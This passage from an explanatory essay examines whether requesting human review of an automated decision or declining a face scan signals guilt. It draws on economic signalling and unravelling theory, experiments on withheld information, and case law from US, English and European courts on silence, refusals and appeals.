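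Any requirement between one and two years has this effect. If employers asked for only half a year, the less productive workers would study too, and employers could not use the diploma to tell the two groups apart. This outcome, called pooling, also occurs at the benefits agency when everyone asks for review. In the other two cases the agency's claimants partly separate, and the difference between those who ask and those who don't runs in opposite directions.

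In Spence's model, two kinds of worker can be told apart because the signal is harder for one kind to send than for the other. It is less clear that review requests work this way, since filling in the form and waiting six weeks is about as tedious for an honest claimant as for a dishonest one. If the two groups request reviews at different rates, it is more likely because they expect different outcomes.

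### Appeals as a way to find errors

A well-known economic defence of appeals rests on expectations of this kind. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) argues that the losing party often knows something about whether the decision was wrong, and that letting that party decide whether to appeal uses this knowledge. The higher court then reconsiders only some cases, which may cost less than making every first decision more accurate.

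The argument requires the cost of appealing to fall within a particular range, which Shavell describes in his *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996). People expect a larger return from appealing a mistaken decision than a correct one. If the cost lies between those two returns, they appeal mistaken decisions but not correct ones.

Suppose €1,000 is at stake, and a wrongly refused claimant has a 70 percent chance of winning a review while a rightly refused one has a 10 percent chance. Their expected returns are €700 and €100. If the form, the waiting and the worry cost each of them the equivalent of €300, only the wrongly refused claimant asks. If asking costs the equivalent of €50, both ask, and adding a €250 fee would deter the rightly refused claimant. If asking costs the equivalent of €900, neither asks, and a €600 subsidy would lead only the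 wrongly refused claimant to ask.

Fear of looking guilty discourages people from asking for a review, much as a fee does. In this model, it first deters those who were rightly refused, because they expect the least from a review. Fear therefore makes a request more favourable evidence about the person who makes it, at least until it is strong enough to deter everybody. For fear to make a request evidence of guilt, one of the model's assumptions has to be false. Innocent claimants might feel the stigma more than fraudulent ones do, or they might no longer believe that a reviewer would recognise the mistake.

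Several of the model's other conditions may not hold for automated decisions. People must have a rough idea of whether the decision was wrong, but a claimant may not if her letter says only that her payment has stopped. Reviewers must side with people who were wronged more often than with others, which they will not do if they simply approve the software's output. Requesting a review must also be about equally difficult for everyone, with about as much depending on the result. A claimant with savings can wait for a review, while one who owes rent on Friday may take whatever the agency offers. Whether people request a review then depends on their wealth as well as on whether they were wronged.

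Shavell also assumed that appeal judges would draw no conclusion from the fact that someone had appealed. Schwartz (1995) disputed this assumption in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*. If only wronged people appeal, a rational judge would infer from any appeal that the decision was wrong and reverse it without reviewing the case. Once people realise this, those with correct decisions against them will appeal too, and judges can no longer infer anything from an appeal. Schwartz saw no way to separate the two groups through costs, as in Spence's model, because the state cannot tell which appellants to charge more. He doubted that the situation had any stable outcome.

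Shavell's 1995 article had anticipated the problem and proposed that procedural rules should forbid judges to consider the fact that an appeal was brought. Schwartz objected that a judge has no reason to obey such a rule once the appeal is in front of him. Shavell replied that the civil procedure teachers he consulted thought it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite that fact as a reason for his ruling. But a judge can be influenced by it without citing it.

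Schwartz worried about an inference that favours the person who appeals, whereas the benefits claimant fears one that counts against her. Both inferences weaken the link between being wronged and asking for review, because a reviewer who rewards requests attracts people with nothing to complain about, and one who punishes them may deter people who have been wronged.

Real appeals fall far short of perfect sorting. Shavell (2010) says in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that people in the United States file hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and that about three-quarters fail. This failure rate alone cannot show that an appeal is a bad sign, because appealed decisions have to be compared with those that were not appealed. If one in four appealed decisions is wrong and only one in twenty of the others is, an appeal is strong evidence of a mistake, even though most appeals fail.

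In the same article, Shavell proposes letting appellants choose between a full appeal and a cheaper preliminary look, in which the court decides whether the case deserves a hearing. He considers that choosing the cheaper option might signal to the court that the appellant was unsure of winning. If an agency offered both a quick recheck and a full review, its reviewers could likewise infer how confident a claimant was from which one the claimant picked.

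### Opt-outs and unravelling

A person who asks for a review invites the agency to look at more information about her, while a person who opts out withholds some. The theory of withheld information leads to much less favorable conclusions about the person who opts out.

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that when disclosure is free and verifiable, people with good information will disclose it, and others will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) illustrates it with a standard example. A seller has a crate that holds up to 100 oranges. The buyer cannot open it before purchase but can count the oranges later, and the penalties for lying are severe. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because a silent seller gets a lower price. The buyer then knows that a silent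 seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 speaks up too. This continues down to the seller with one orange, so staying silent no longer hides anything from the buyer.

Peppet, a law professor, applied this to privacy. His examples include a car insurer that gave customers up to 25 percent off their premiums if they let a device record how they drove. Careful drivers gain a discount at first, but Peppet fears that the insurer will later treat a refusal as an admission of bad driving. The law had mostly responded to threats to privacy by giving people more control over their data. He argues that this control doesn't protect them here, because others can penalise them for how they use it.

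Peppet describes another insurer that offered a discount to families who installed a device that reported a teenager's driving to the parents. The insurer never saw the reports. It took the family's willingness to be monitored as a sign of responsibility, and an insurer that reasons this way could just as easily take unwillingness as a sign of irresponsibility.

His closest parallel to the airport face scans is from León, Mexico, where a company was installing iris scanners to control access to banks, medical centres and public transport. Convicted criminals had to enrol first, and the company expected others to volunteer for the convenience. One of its executives told a reporter that once masses of people had joined, opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than taking part. The executive was selling the scanners, so he had an interest in making refusal seem futile, but his reasoning is sound.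 As more people with nothing to hide enrol, people with something to hide make up a growing share of those who refuse.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose, using invented figures, that one airline passenger in 100,000 is using somebody else's licence, that all such passengers decline the face scan, and that 2 percent of honest passengers decline it too. Impostors are then 50 times as likely to decline as honest passengers (a likelihood ratio of 50), but only about one refuser in 2,000 is an impostor. If the honest rate fell to 0.1 percent, the ratio would be 1,000 and about one refuser in 100 would be an impostor. In both cases, an officer who thought refusal was suspicious would be right, but he would be wrong about nearly everyone he suspected.

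Unravelling is often incomplete in practice, and Peppet goes through the reasons:

- The silent person may have nothing to disclose. A seller who has never counted his oranges cannot prove that he doesn't know the number, and a buyer who realises this cannot be sure what his silence means.
- The other side may not draw the inference. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States, makers of low-fat salad dressing labelled the fat content and makers of fattier dressing did not. Alan Mathios, who studied the market, suggested that shoppers could not tell how bad an unlabelled dressing might be, because there is no obvious upper limit.
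- People may refuse on principle. A study of about 3,000 applicants to American colleges that made SAT scores optional found that the highest scorers submitted theirs but some in the middle did not. Women and African Americans were more likely to withhold even respectable scores, perhaps because many in those groups regarded the test as biased.

The third reason matters most for opt-outs. If many people refuse a face scan because they object to it, refusing reveals little about whether someone is hiding an identity. Privacy reasons like those passengers gave the Algorithmic Justice League would keep the refusers a mixed group. Peppet doubts that such norms last when the information is worth money and concludes that the known limits will do little to preserve privacy.

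People who refuse on principle may also be disadvantaged. Ackfeld and Güth (2023) argue in *Personal information disclosure under competition for benefits* that when peers compete by disclosing, people who resemble the others but value their privacy more may feel pressed to give it up. They may end up worse off than if nobody could disclose.

### Experiments on withheld information

Under the theory, the harshest conclusion people draw about someone who stays silent is that they have the worst possible secret. In some experiments, participants judged silent people even more harshly. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people judge someone who chooses not to answer a question. Akpan (2016) gives figures for several of them in *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release*, an article for the American broadcaster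 PBS.

In the most telling study, 178 participants played employers choosing between two job applicants. One admitted getting an F, the lowest possible grade, and the other declined to answer the question about grades. The second applicant's grades could not have been worse and might have been better, yet 89 percent of participants chose the applicant who admitted the F. They thought both had probably failed but considered the one who refused to answer less trustworthy.

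In another experiment, 126 participants chose which of two people they would rather date. One admitted to not usually telling partners about a sexually transmitted disease, and the other declined to answer. Sixty-four percent chose the person who admitted it. According to the Harvard Gazette (2016), participants preferred people who answered even after learning that the withheld fact was less unpleasant than the admitted one.

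Unravelling cannot explain this, because a buyer who assumes the worst about a silent seller expects nothing worse than the worst case, one orange. These participants also drew a conclusion about character from the refusal itself. If officials do the same, a passenger who declines a face scan and then proves her identity in a manual check may settle the officer's doubts about who she is without changing his opinion of her character.

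People seem bad at foreseeing this. John and colleagues also asked 103 participants to imagine that they had smoked marijuana and were filling out a job application that asked about drug use. Seventy percent chose not to answer. A similarly sized group in the role of employers preferred an applicant who admitted using drugs over one who did not answer.

The experiments have limits as evidence about safeguards. Participants made hypothetical decisions, and none was an official handling a real case. Because they chose between two people, the results show which one they preferred but not by how much, so the 89 percent could reflect a slight preference that nearly everyone shared. The experiments also compared the person who withheld an answer with somebody who had answered the same question. John and colleagues did find that the negative judgments appear when a person chooses to withhold. An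 officer is therefore more likely to think badly of a passenger who declines the camera than of one whose checkpoint has no camera.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) seems to find the opposite. In the experiment, a sender had private information and could disclose it or keep quiet, and a receiver had to act on what the sender did. Suppose the information is a number from 1 to 5, the receiver tries to guess it, and the sender wants the guess to be high. In theory, a sender with any number above 1 should reveal it, so a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

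Instead, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing. If receivers guess 2 when they hear nothing, a sender with a 1 benefits from staying silent. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

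The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Jin and colleagues studied how well people guess the hidden fact, and many of their receivers guessed too generously. In John and colleagues' work, which studied which person people prefer, participants disliked the one who refused. An official could make both mistakes with the same passenger, underestimating the chance that she is an impostor and still thinking her dishonest.

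Feedback may matter too. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. An insurer with years of claims data gets plenty of feedback and could learn to assume the worst about silence. An airport officer rarely finds out whether a refusal meant anything, so his suspicion may have little basis in experience.

### When a review request also withholds something

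None of these experiments involved anyone asking for a review, so it would be a mistake to apply them to review requests without adjustment. A claimant who asks a human to read her tenancy papers is like the seller who offers to open the crate. By the logic of unravelling, suspicion should fall on the people who don't ask. A reviewer who suspects the passenger for hiding her face needs a different reason to suspect the claimant for asking someone to look at her file.

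Some safeguards both invite review and remove information. A borrower who disputes a debt offers to prove that the entry is wrong, but the dispute may also take the debt out of her credit score. The FHA's reason for sending her file to an underwriter therefore resembles the reasoning about opt-outs. If the dispute had no effect on the score, a lender would have much less reason to be wary of it.

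A claimant who asks for a review may also seem to be withholding something later. Suppose she asks for a human to look at her case, and the reviewer requests two years of bank statements, which nobody would have asked for otherwise. If she sends only one year's, the reviewer may suspect that the missing year shows a partner's wages. That may be true, but she may instead have closed the account and lost the papers. In that case, like the seller who never counted his oranges, she can't prove that she has nothing to disclose.

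## How do criminal courts treat silence, refusals and appeals?

Criminal courts had to deal with rights that can make their users look bad long before anyone automated a decision. A defendant may decline to testify, a traveller may refuse to let the police search his bag, and a convicted person may appeal. The courts have no single rule on whether such choices can be held against the people who make them. An American prosecutor may not tell a jury that silence at trial suggests guilt, but he may tell it that a driver refused a blood-alcohol test. A prisoner who wins an appeal can receive a longer sentence the second time, though sometimes only if the judge gives a good reason.

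### Silence at trial

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. This privilege against self-incrimination lets a defendant decline to testify. By the 1960s most states also barred prosecutors from drawing the jury's attention to a defendant's decision not to testify, but California's constitution expressly allowed it.

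The U.S. Supreme Court's *Griffin v. California* (1965) concerned a man on trial for murder. Witnesses had seen him with the victim on the evening of her death, and evidence placed him in the alley where her body lay. He did not testify on the question of guilt. The prosecutor listed things the defendant must know, such as how blood got onto the concrete steps, and told the jury that the victim could not give her side of the story and the defendant would not. The judge told jurors that silence did not prove guilt by itself and meant nothing on matters outside the defendant's knowledge. But if he could have denied or explained the evidence and did not, they could treat his silence as a sign that the evidence was true. The jury convicted him, and he received a death sentence.

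The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that comment of this kind penalizes defendants for using a constitutional right, because it "cuts down on the privilege by making its assertion costly". That reason would apply even if guilty defendants stayed silent ten times as often as innocent ones. The Court also thought silence was a weaker sign of guilt than it looks, because an honest but nervous person may make a terrible witness, and a defendant with a criminal record may choose not to testify because doing so could let the prosecutor tell the jury about his earlier convictions. Whether the ban helps innocent defendants is disputed.

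Justice Stewart, in a dissent joined by Justice White, saw no compulsion in the case. The framers of the Fifth Amendment had in mind courts that jailed or mutilated suspects for refusing to answer. He thought a prosecutor's remark about something the jurors could see for themselves was very minor by comparison. He also feared that jurors without guidance might draw broader conclusions than California's instruction allowed.

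The U.S. Supreme Court's *Carter v. Kentucky* (1981) concerned jurors' own suspicions about a defendant's silence. Police had chased and caught Lonnie Joe Carter near a burgled hardware store. He decided not to testify after his lawyer warned him that the prosecutor could bring up his previous convictions if he did. He asked the judge to tell the jury not to hold his silence against him, and the judge refused. Kentucky's courts reasoned that the instruction would be a comment on his silence and would remind jurors of it. The jury convicted him and, after hearing about his record, sentenced him to twenty years as a persistent offender.

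Stewart wrote the opinion this time, and the Court sided with Carter. Jurors notice when a defendant does not testify, and they may well conclude that he is guilty if nobody tells them otherwise. A judge cannot stop them from speculating, but if the defendant asks, he must minimize it by instructing them not to infer guilt from silence. How far jurors follow such instructions is a separate question. An agency would face Kentucky's worry too if it told its reviewers to ignore the fact that a claimant had asked for review.

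The U.S. Supreme Court extended the ban to sentencing in *Mitchell v. United States* (1999). Amanda Mitchell pleaded guilty to selling cocaine as part of a conspiracy but disputed the amount. If it came to five kilograms, the judge had to give her at least ten years. Three documented sales added up to two ounces, but other members of the conspiracy testified that she had sold cocaine regularly for a year and a half. She said nothing, and the judge believed the witnesses partly because she had not contradicted them. He told her, "I held it against you that you didn't come forward today". The Court ruled five to four that he could not use her silence to decide the facts of the crime, but it left open whether a judge may treat silence as a lack of remorse.

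Justice Scalia's dissent attacked the logic of the whole line of cases. He argued that if he asked his son whether he had seen a forbidden film, the boy's silence would suggest that he had. Scalia also made a practical point that applies to any ban on adverse inferences. If a judge may hold silence against a defendant when assessing her remorse but not when assessing the quantity of drugs, nobody can usually tell how he used it. Mitchell could prove that the judge had held her silence against her because he explained his reasoning in open court, but a benefits officer who has read *Mitchell* would leave such reasoning unstated.

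### Silence outside a criminal trial

*Griffin* left some large gaps. *The Extraordinary Trajectory of Griffin* (2017) mentions two, silence before trial and silence in civil cases. The Court has since ruled on both, giving much less protection than in *Griffin*.

The civil rule comes from a prison discipline case, *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976). Palmigiano was serving a life sentence for murder in Rhode Island when officers accused him of inciting a disturbance. The disciplinary board told him that he might also be prosecuted and that he could remain silent, but that it would hold his silence against him. He stayed silent and spent thirty days in punitive segregation. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the procedure. It reasoned that a disciplinary hearing is not a criminal trial, that the state's interest in it goes beyond winning a conviction, and that forbidding boards to draw inferences from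 silence would make their decisions less accurate.

The ruling depended on two facts: under Rhode Island's rules silence alone was not enough to find a prisoner guilty, and the board also had written reports of the incident. This distinguished the case from earlier ones, in which the Court had struck down automatic penalties against public employees who were dismissed, and architects who lost government contracts, because they refused to give up the privilege. So in civil matters the government may generally weigh a person's silence along with other evidence, but it may not impose a serious economic loss for the refusal alone.

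Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought this distinction was poor. He argued that if the state may not take away a man's job for staying silent, it may not use his silence to help put him in segregation either. The decision has mattered far outside prisons because the Court cited a general rule that the Fifth Amendment allows such inferences against parties to civil cases. According to *Legal Consequences of Asserting the Fifth Amendment in Non-criminal Cases*, lawyers now cite *Baxter* as the leading authority for drawing an adverse inference in any proceeding except a criminal trial or sentencing.

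The U.S. Supreme Court considered silence before a trial in *Salinas v. Texas* (2013). Genovevo Salinas went voluntarily to a Houston police station to talk about the murder of two brothers. He answered questions for most of an hour. When an officer asked whether his shotgun would match the shells from the scene, Salinas looked at the floor, bit his lip and did not answer. The prosecutor told the jury that an innocent person would have denied it. The jury convicted Salinas, and he received a twenty-year prison sentence.

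He lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four, but the five disagreed on the reason. Three held that a person must normally claim the privilege to be protected by it, and that falling silent does not count as a claim. The other two would have ruled against him even if he had claimed it, so it is unclear whether doing so would have helped him. The three acknowledged that such silence is ambiguous, since a suspect might be inventing a lie, protecting someone else or just embarrassed. They concluded that he had to explain his silence because only he knew the reason for it. The four dissenters thought the reason was obvious from the question he had declined to answer.

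The rule would suit lawyers better than airline passengers. A passenger who steps around the camera and holds out her licence may think she has clearly opted out. The three justices' reasoning would put her in a weaker position than a passenger who tells the officer she is using her right to decline.

One exception in *Salinas* could help people more. Police have to tell an arrested suspect that he may remain silent, and the Court held in 1976 that prosecutors cannot then use his silence against him. The warning implies that silence will carry no penalty, so penalizing it would be unfair. The TSA has gone further by telling passengers in writing that they can decline a face scan without consequences. The analogy is good, but the 1976 rule covers evidence at criminal trials, not how long an officer takes to check a licence.

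### Refusing a search or a test

An opt-out resembles a refused search more than it resembles silence, and two Supreme Court cases point in opposite directions.

Police in Broward County, Florida, used to board long-distance buses and ask passengers for permission to search their luggage. Two officers picked out Terrance Bostick with no particular reason to suspect him, checked his ticket and identification, found nothing wrong with either, and asked to search his bags. They found cocaine. Bostick denied agreeing to the search, but the Florida courts found that he had agreed and that the officers had told him he could refuse.

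Florida's highest court had ruled that police always seized bus passengers when they questioned them and asked to search their belongings, because the passengers had nowhere to go. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this rule in *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), holding that the test is whether a reasonable passenger would have felt free to say no. Bostick argued that no reasonable person would freely agree to a search that would turn up his own drugs. The Court answered that the test presupposes an innocent person.

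In *Bostick*, the Court said that refusing to cooperate, "without more", does not give the police enough reason to detain someone. This was almost an aside, since Bostick himself had not refused, but it is the sentence in the case that matters for opt-outs. Consent would mean nothing without this rule, because if officers could detain everyone who said no, a passenger would be choosing between agreeing to a search and being detained, which might lead to a search anyway. The rule prevents an officer from relying on the refusal alone, but it does not clearly require him to disregard the refusal when he also thinks that the passenger looks nervous.

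In the U.S. Supreme Court case *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983), officers had arrested a driver on suspicion of drunk driving. They asked him to take a blood-alcohol test and warned that he could lose his licence if he declined. He refused, saying, according to the Court's opinion, "I'm too drunk, I won't pass the test". South Dakota law allowed prosecutors to use a refusal as evidence at trial, and the Court ruled that they could do so even though the officers had not told him his refusal could be used that way.

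The Court reasoned that nobody had coerced him into refusing. In an earlier case, it had allowed a state to take a suspect's blood against his will because, as *South Dakota v. Neville 459 U.S. 553 (1983)* explains, the privilege covers testimony and not physical evidence from the body. South Dakota could therefore have insisted on the test. It instead gave drivers the extra option of refusing, and it could attach a penalty to that choice. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Court barred states from making it a crime to refuse a warrantless blood test, but said it was not casting doubt on laws that use refusal as evidence.

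A face scan also collects physical evidence. A passenger who declines one is not refusing to testify, so *Griffin* would do little to help her, and the reasoning in *Neville* fits her situation closely. A government that is free to require the scan could say that it had merely offered an alternative on its own terms.

The facts are much less alike. Police had already arrested Neville, and a sober driver in his position has an excellent reason to take the test because it would clear him. Refusing is therefore strong evidence even without the remark about being too drunk. An honest passenger gains almost nothing by accepting the scan, because an officer can check her licence by eye, so her refusal is far weaker evidence against her. Under *Bostick*, officers cannot detain her on the basis of her refusal, but she has to go through security screening anyway, and the rule does not ensure that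 the screening is short or polite.

### Harsher treatment after an appeal

Someone who asks for a review is closer to a convicted person who appeals than to someone who stays silent or refuses something. For appeals, the US Supreme Court has developed a different kind of protection. The Court considers whether the person ended up worse off than before the appeal.

*North Carolina v. Pearce* (1969) decided two cases together. In one, William Rice had pleaded guilty to four burglary charges in Alabama without a lawyer and received ten years in total. After he got the convictions set aside, the state retried him on three of the charges. He received twenty-five years, with no credit for the time he had already served, and Alabama offered no explanation.

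The Court allowed longer sentences after a retrial, but held that a judge must not use one to punish a defendant for having successfully attacked his first conviction. It also held that defendants should not have to fear such punishment, since the fear alone might keep them from appealing. A bad motive is very hard to prove, so the Court set a rule that did not depend on proving one. A judge who increased the sentence had to put the reasons on record and base them on objective information about something the defendant had done since the first sentencing.

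This avoids Scalia's difficulty, because anybody can see that twenty-five is more than ten. Mitchell could show how the judge had used her silence only because he told her. But the rule detects nothing unless the outcome gets worse, so it doesn't catch an appeal judge who thinks less of people who appeal and therefore leaves a wrong decision standing. The housing benefit claimant faces the same problem. Her payment has already stopped, so a reviewer who held the request against her would most likely just confirm the suspension.

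*Blackledge v. Perry* (1974) extended the rule to prosecutors. Jimmy Perry, a prisoner in North Carolina, fought another inmate, and a lower court gave him six months for a minor assault. State law entitled him to a completely new trial in a higher court if he asked for one. When he did, the prosecutor replaced the charge with a serious one based on the same fight, and Perry was sentenced to five to seven years. The Supreme Court ruled for him without finding that the prosecutor had acted out of spite. New trials take up prosecutors' time and may set convicted people free, so prosecutors have an interest in discouraging them, and they can do so if the state lets them raise the charge.

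Two years earlier, in *Colten v. Kentucky* (1972), the Court had refused to presume ill will when a different court heard the case afresh and imposed a heavier penalty. The second court had no earlier decision of its own to defend and no obvious reason to resent the defendant. By this logic, a benefits claimant should worry more about a review by the team that flagged her than about one by an outsider, especially if the team's budget pays for the extra work.

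#### Two exceptions

Paul Hayes faced two to ten years in Kentucky for passing a forged $88.30 cheque. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if he pleaded guilty. If Hayes insisted on a trial, the prosecutor would charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a mandatory life sentence because of his two earlier convictions. Hayes insisted on a trial and was sentenced to life.

In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld Hayes's sentence by five votes to four. Like Perry's prosecutor, Hayes's had raised the charge because the defendant used his right to a trial, and he was open about it. The majority thought this openness counted in his favour. In its view, the give and take of plea bargaining involves no retaliation as long as the accused is free to accept or reject the offer. Justice Thomas later used the case in his *Mitchell* dissent to argue against the ban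 on commenting on silence. He argued that a prosecutor's remark to the jury burdens a defendant no more than a threat of heavier charges, which the Court allows.

Hayes's case makes the law on appeals look rather less principled than *Pearce* suggests. A penalty that would be unlawful if the state imposed it afterwards without warning can become lawful if the state announces it first and calls the alternative a discount. An agency could similarly offer flagged claimants a small repayment if they accept the decision and threaten a full fraud investigation if they ask for a review.

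The other exception matters more for automated decisions. In *Alabama v. Smith* (1989), a man had pleaded guilty to burglary and rape in return for the state dropping a third charge, and the judge sentenced him to thirty years. An appeal court threw out the plea because nobody had properly explained the possible penalties to him. At trial, the same judge heard the victim's full evidence, and after the jury convicted the man on all three charges, the judge imposed life sentences and a further 150 years. The Supreme Court held that the harsher sentence raised no presumption of vindictiveness. A judge learns much more about the crime and the defendant from a trial than from a guilty plea, and the new information probably explains the increase. The Court overruled the part of *Pearce* that had helped Rice, whose first sentence had also followed a guilty plea. A defendant in this position can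 still win, but has to prove that the judge was vindictive.

An automated flag rests on a few fields in a database, and a human review will nearly always uncover more. For example, a claimant might ask for a review, and the reviewer might request two years of bank statements, which show small cash payments that she never declared. If the agency then demands money back as well as stopping the benefit, it can say, as the Alabama judge did, that it has learned more since the first decision. Because that would be true, courts would have little reason to presume retaliation. The protection in *Pearce* is strongest when both decisions rest on the same evidence, which will seldom be the case when a person reviews a decision made by software.

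### Inferences under conditions in England and Europe

In England and Wales, by contrast, the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a court draw "such inferences as appear proper" from silence in limited circumstances. Section 34 covers suspects who stay silent during police questioning and then rely at trial on a fact they had not mentioned. Section 35 covers defendants who do not testify. Two further sections cover suspects who fail to explain an incriminating object or mark, or their presence at the scene.

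Section 34 allows a court to draw an inference from a suspect's failure to mention a fact only if police had cautioned him that silence may harm his defence and he could reasonably have been expected to mention the fact at the time. A later amendment rules out the inference if he was in police detention and had no chance to consult a solicitor. Under section 38, no court may convict anybody solely on an inference from silence.

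These conditions would protect the benefits claimant. When she asks for a review, she explains for the first time that her brother never lived with her. An officer might find the delay suspicious, but an English criminal court could not draw any inference from her earlier silence. Nobody had asked her, nobody had warned her that keeping quiet could count against her, and she did not know that an entry in a register was about to cost her the rent.

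The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, accepted this general approach in *John Murray v United Kingdom* (1996). Police in Belfast had found Murray on the stairs of a house where the IRA was holding an informer captive. He never explained his presence, either to the police or at trial. Northern Ireland already had rules similar to those in the 1994 act, and a judge sitting without a jury used Murray's silence in convicting him.

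The Strasbourg court held that the right to silence is not absolute. A court may not convict somebody solely or mainly because he stayed silent, but it may take his silence into account where the evidence clearly calls for an explanation from him. The Strasbourg court found it fair to draw an inference from Murray's silence because the evidence against him was strong and an experienced judge had explained his reasoning in writing. Murray did win on another point, because police had kept him from a solicitor for his first 48 hours in detention, when he had to decide whether to speak and either choice could damage his defence.

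*Condron v United Kingdom* (2000) concerned what a judge must tell a jury about a defendant's silence. William and Karen Condron were heroin addicts whom police suspected of dealing. Their solicitor thought withdrawal had left them unfit for interview and advised them to say nothing, although a police doctor disagreed. At trial they offered innocent explanations for what the police had seen. The judge allowed the jury to hold their earlier silence against them despite the solicitor's advice. The Strasbourg court found the trial unfair. The judge should have told the jurors to hold the silence against the couple only if satisfied that they had kept quiet because they had no answer, or none that would stand up to cross-examination. Because juries give no reasons, nobody could check how much weight this one had given to the silence.

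*Condron* requires the jury to rule out innocent explanations for the particular defendants' silence before holding it against them. Under Bayes' rule, silence is evidence of guilt if guilty people keep quiet more often than innocent ones, but *Condron* does not let the jury rely on that alone. Ruling out the innocent explanations is much harder, and *Salinas* does not require an American jury to do it.

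The European Union has since adopted a stricter rule for its own members. Under Article 7(5) of Directive 2016/343, using the right to remain silent "shall not be used against" suspects or treated as evidence of the offence. The United Kingdom never took part in the directive. The directive's preamble allows national rules on how courts assess evidence to continue, provided they respect the rights of the defence. This leaves some room to argue about what a judge may conclude from evidence that a silent defendant doesn't explain. Like *Neville*, the directive treats physical evidence differently from speech, and lets authorities use lawful powers to collect evidence such as breath and blood samples.

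### What is left for civil and administrative decisions

The directive covers only criminal proceedings, and its preamble expressly excludes civil and administrative ones. It therefore does not apply to most automated decisions. A lender who turns down a mortgage is not accusing the borrower of a crime, and an agency that stops a benefit or an airport officer who checks a licence usually is not making such an accusation either.

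European courts can treat a penalty as criminal even when the law calls it administrative. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €50,000 after he put off a hearing about insider dealing and then declined to answer questions. The EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator cannot punish people for refusing to give answers that might expose them to an administrative penalty severe enough to count as criminal. A claimant may therefore have a right to silence if an agency threatens her with a heavy fine for fraud. She probably has no such right if she only wants her payments restored, and it would be less useful to her then because she needs to explain herself.

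In the United States, *Baxter* would generally let the reviewer consider a gap in her evidence along with the rest of the file, for example if he asks for two years of bank statements and she sends one. Her best argument would come from the cases about dismissed employees and cancelled contracts. The three-justice opinion in *Salinas* described these as cases about threats to withdraw a government benefit, "such as public employment". They concern people who refused to incriminate themselves, so they would not help someone who had only asked for a review. Still, they suggest a distinction between a rule that cuts off everyone who declines to answer and a reviewer who weighs the refusal with everything else. Under that distinction, a fraud model would be permitted to add a few points to the score of anyone who withholds a document, as long as the agency had other evidence too.

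The American cases also bind only the government. Neither the Fifth Amendment nor *Pearce* stops a private lender from distrusting a borrower because she disputed a debt, or a ride-hailing company from treating a driver as difficult because he asked for human review. Any legal protection for them has to come from the statutes that grant the safeguard or from separate rules against retaliation.

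## Does a ban on adverse inferences help the innocent?

A rule that silence can't be held against people protects everyone who stays silent, including the guilty. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in the 1820s that it helps only the guilty, because an innocent person is eager to speak and clear things up. If he was right, a jury that ignores a suspicious silence makes worse decisions without helping the innocent.

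Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, reply that Bentham confused the people who use a right with the people who benefit from it. They compare an innocent suspect to a non-smoker who enjoys the smell of other people's cigarettes and would lose something if smoking were banned. An innocent suspect who always talks may likewise be better off when guilty suspects can safely keep quiet, because otherwise the guilty will tell lies that sound like her true story.

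### How punishing silence could hurt people who speak

The argument treats an interrogation as a game between a suspect and a jury. The suspect knows whether she is guilty but not what evidence the police have. The jury will see the evidence but cannot observe guilt directly. The suspect moves first and can confess, stay silent or tell a story that clears her. Confessing reduces her sentence only slightly.

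If jurors may hold silence against a suspect, they will take it as a sign of guilt, because innocent people talk. Guilty suspects will then tell false stories instead of staying silent. Jurors know this and become less willing to believe any story without proof. An innocent suspect who has only her word may go to prison as a result, though one with a solid alibi is no worse off.

Now suppose the jury has to ignore silence. A guilty suspect who lies risks being exposed by evidence she hasn't seen, and silence carries no such risk. If she keeps quiet, the suspects who talk are innocent, and jurors can believe them. If silence were punished, the guilty would talk too, and jurors could no longer treat talking as a sign of innocence.

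### The argument in numbers

This example is adapted from an appendix to the article, with whole numbers of people and named places to make it easier to follow. A witness has met each of 1,920 suspects once. He met 1,440 at the scene of the crime, so they are guilty. He met 120 at a market, 180 at a wedding and 180 at a clinic.

The witness never lies, but he may be unsure. When the suspect is guilty, the witness can't tell whether he saw him at the crime or at the market in 10 cases out of 24, at the crime or at the wedding in 7, and at the crime or at the clinic in 7. He is unsure about innocent suspects at the same rates. Of the people he met at the market, for instance, he leaves 10 in 24 under suspicion and clears the rest. Suspects must tell their stories before they know what he will say, and the jury convicts anyone whose story he contradicts. Otherwise it convicts if the probability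 of guilt is above 90 percent.

With the ban, the jury judges a silent suspect by the other evidence alone. If the witness hesitates between the crime and the market, the suspect could be one of 600 guilty people or 50 innocent ones, so guilt is 92 percent likely and the jury convicts. If the witness hesitates between the crime and either the wedding or the clinic, guilt is 89 percent likely and the jury acquits. The jury therefore acquits a guilty suspect who stays silent 14 times in 24, whereas the best lie, claiming to have been at the market, matches the witness's account only 10 times in 24. So the guilty stay silent, and the jury believes everyone who speaks.

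Without the ban, silence leads to conviction, so the guilty lie. In the model's solution, three-quarters of them, 1,080 people, claim to have been at the market, and the rest divide evenly between the wedding and the clinic. The witness's account fits the market story for 450 of the people who lie about being there and 50 honest people who were there. The jury cannot tell these 500 people apart, and 90 percent of them are guilty, which leaves it indifferent between convicting and acquitting. It convicts 30 percent, which is 135 guilty people and 15 innocent ones. At that rate, the market lie succeeds as often as each of the other two, so no guilty suspect gains by changing her story.

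| | Silence may not count | Silence may count |
|---|---|---|
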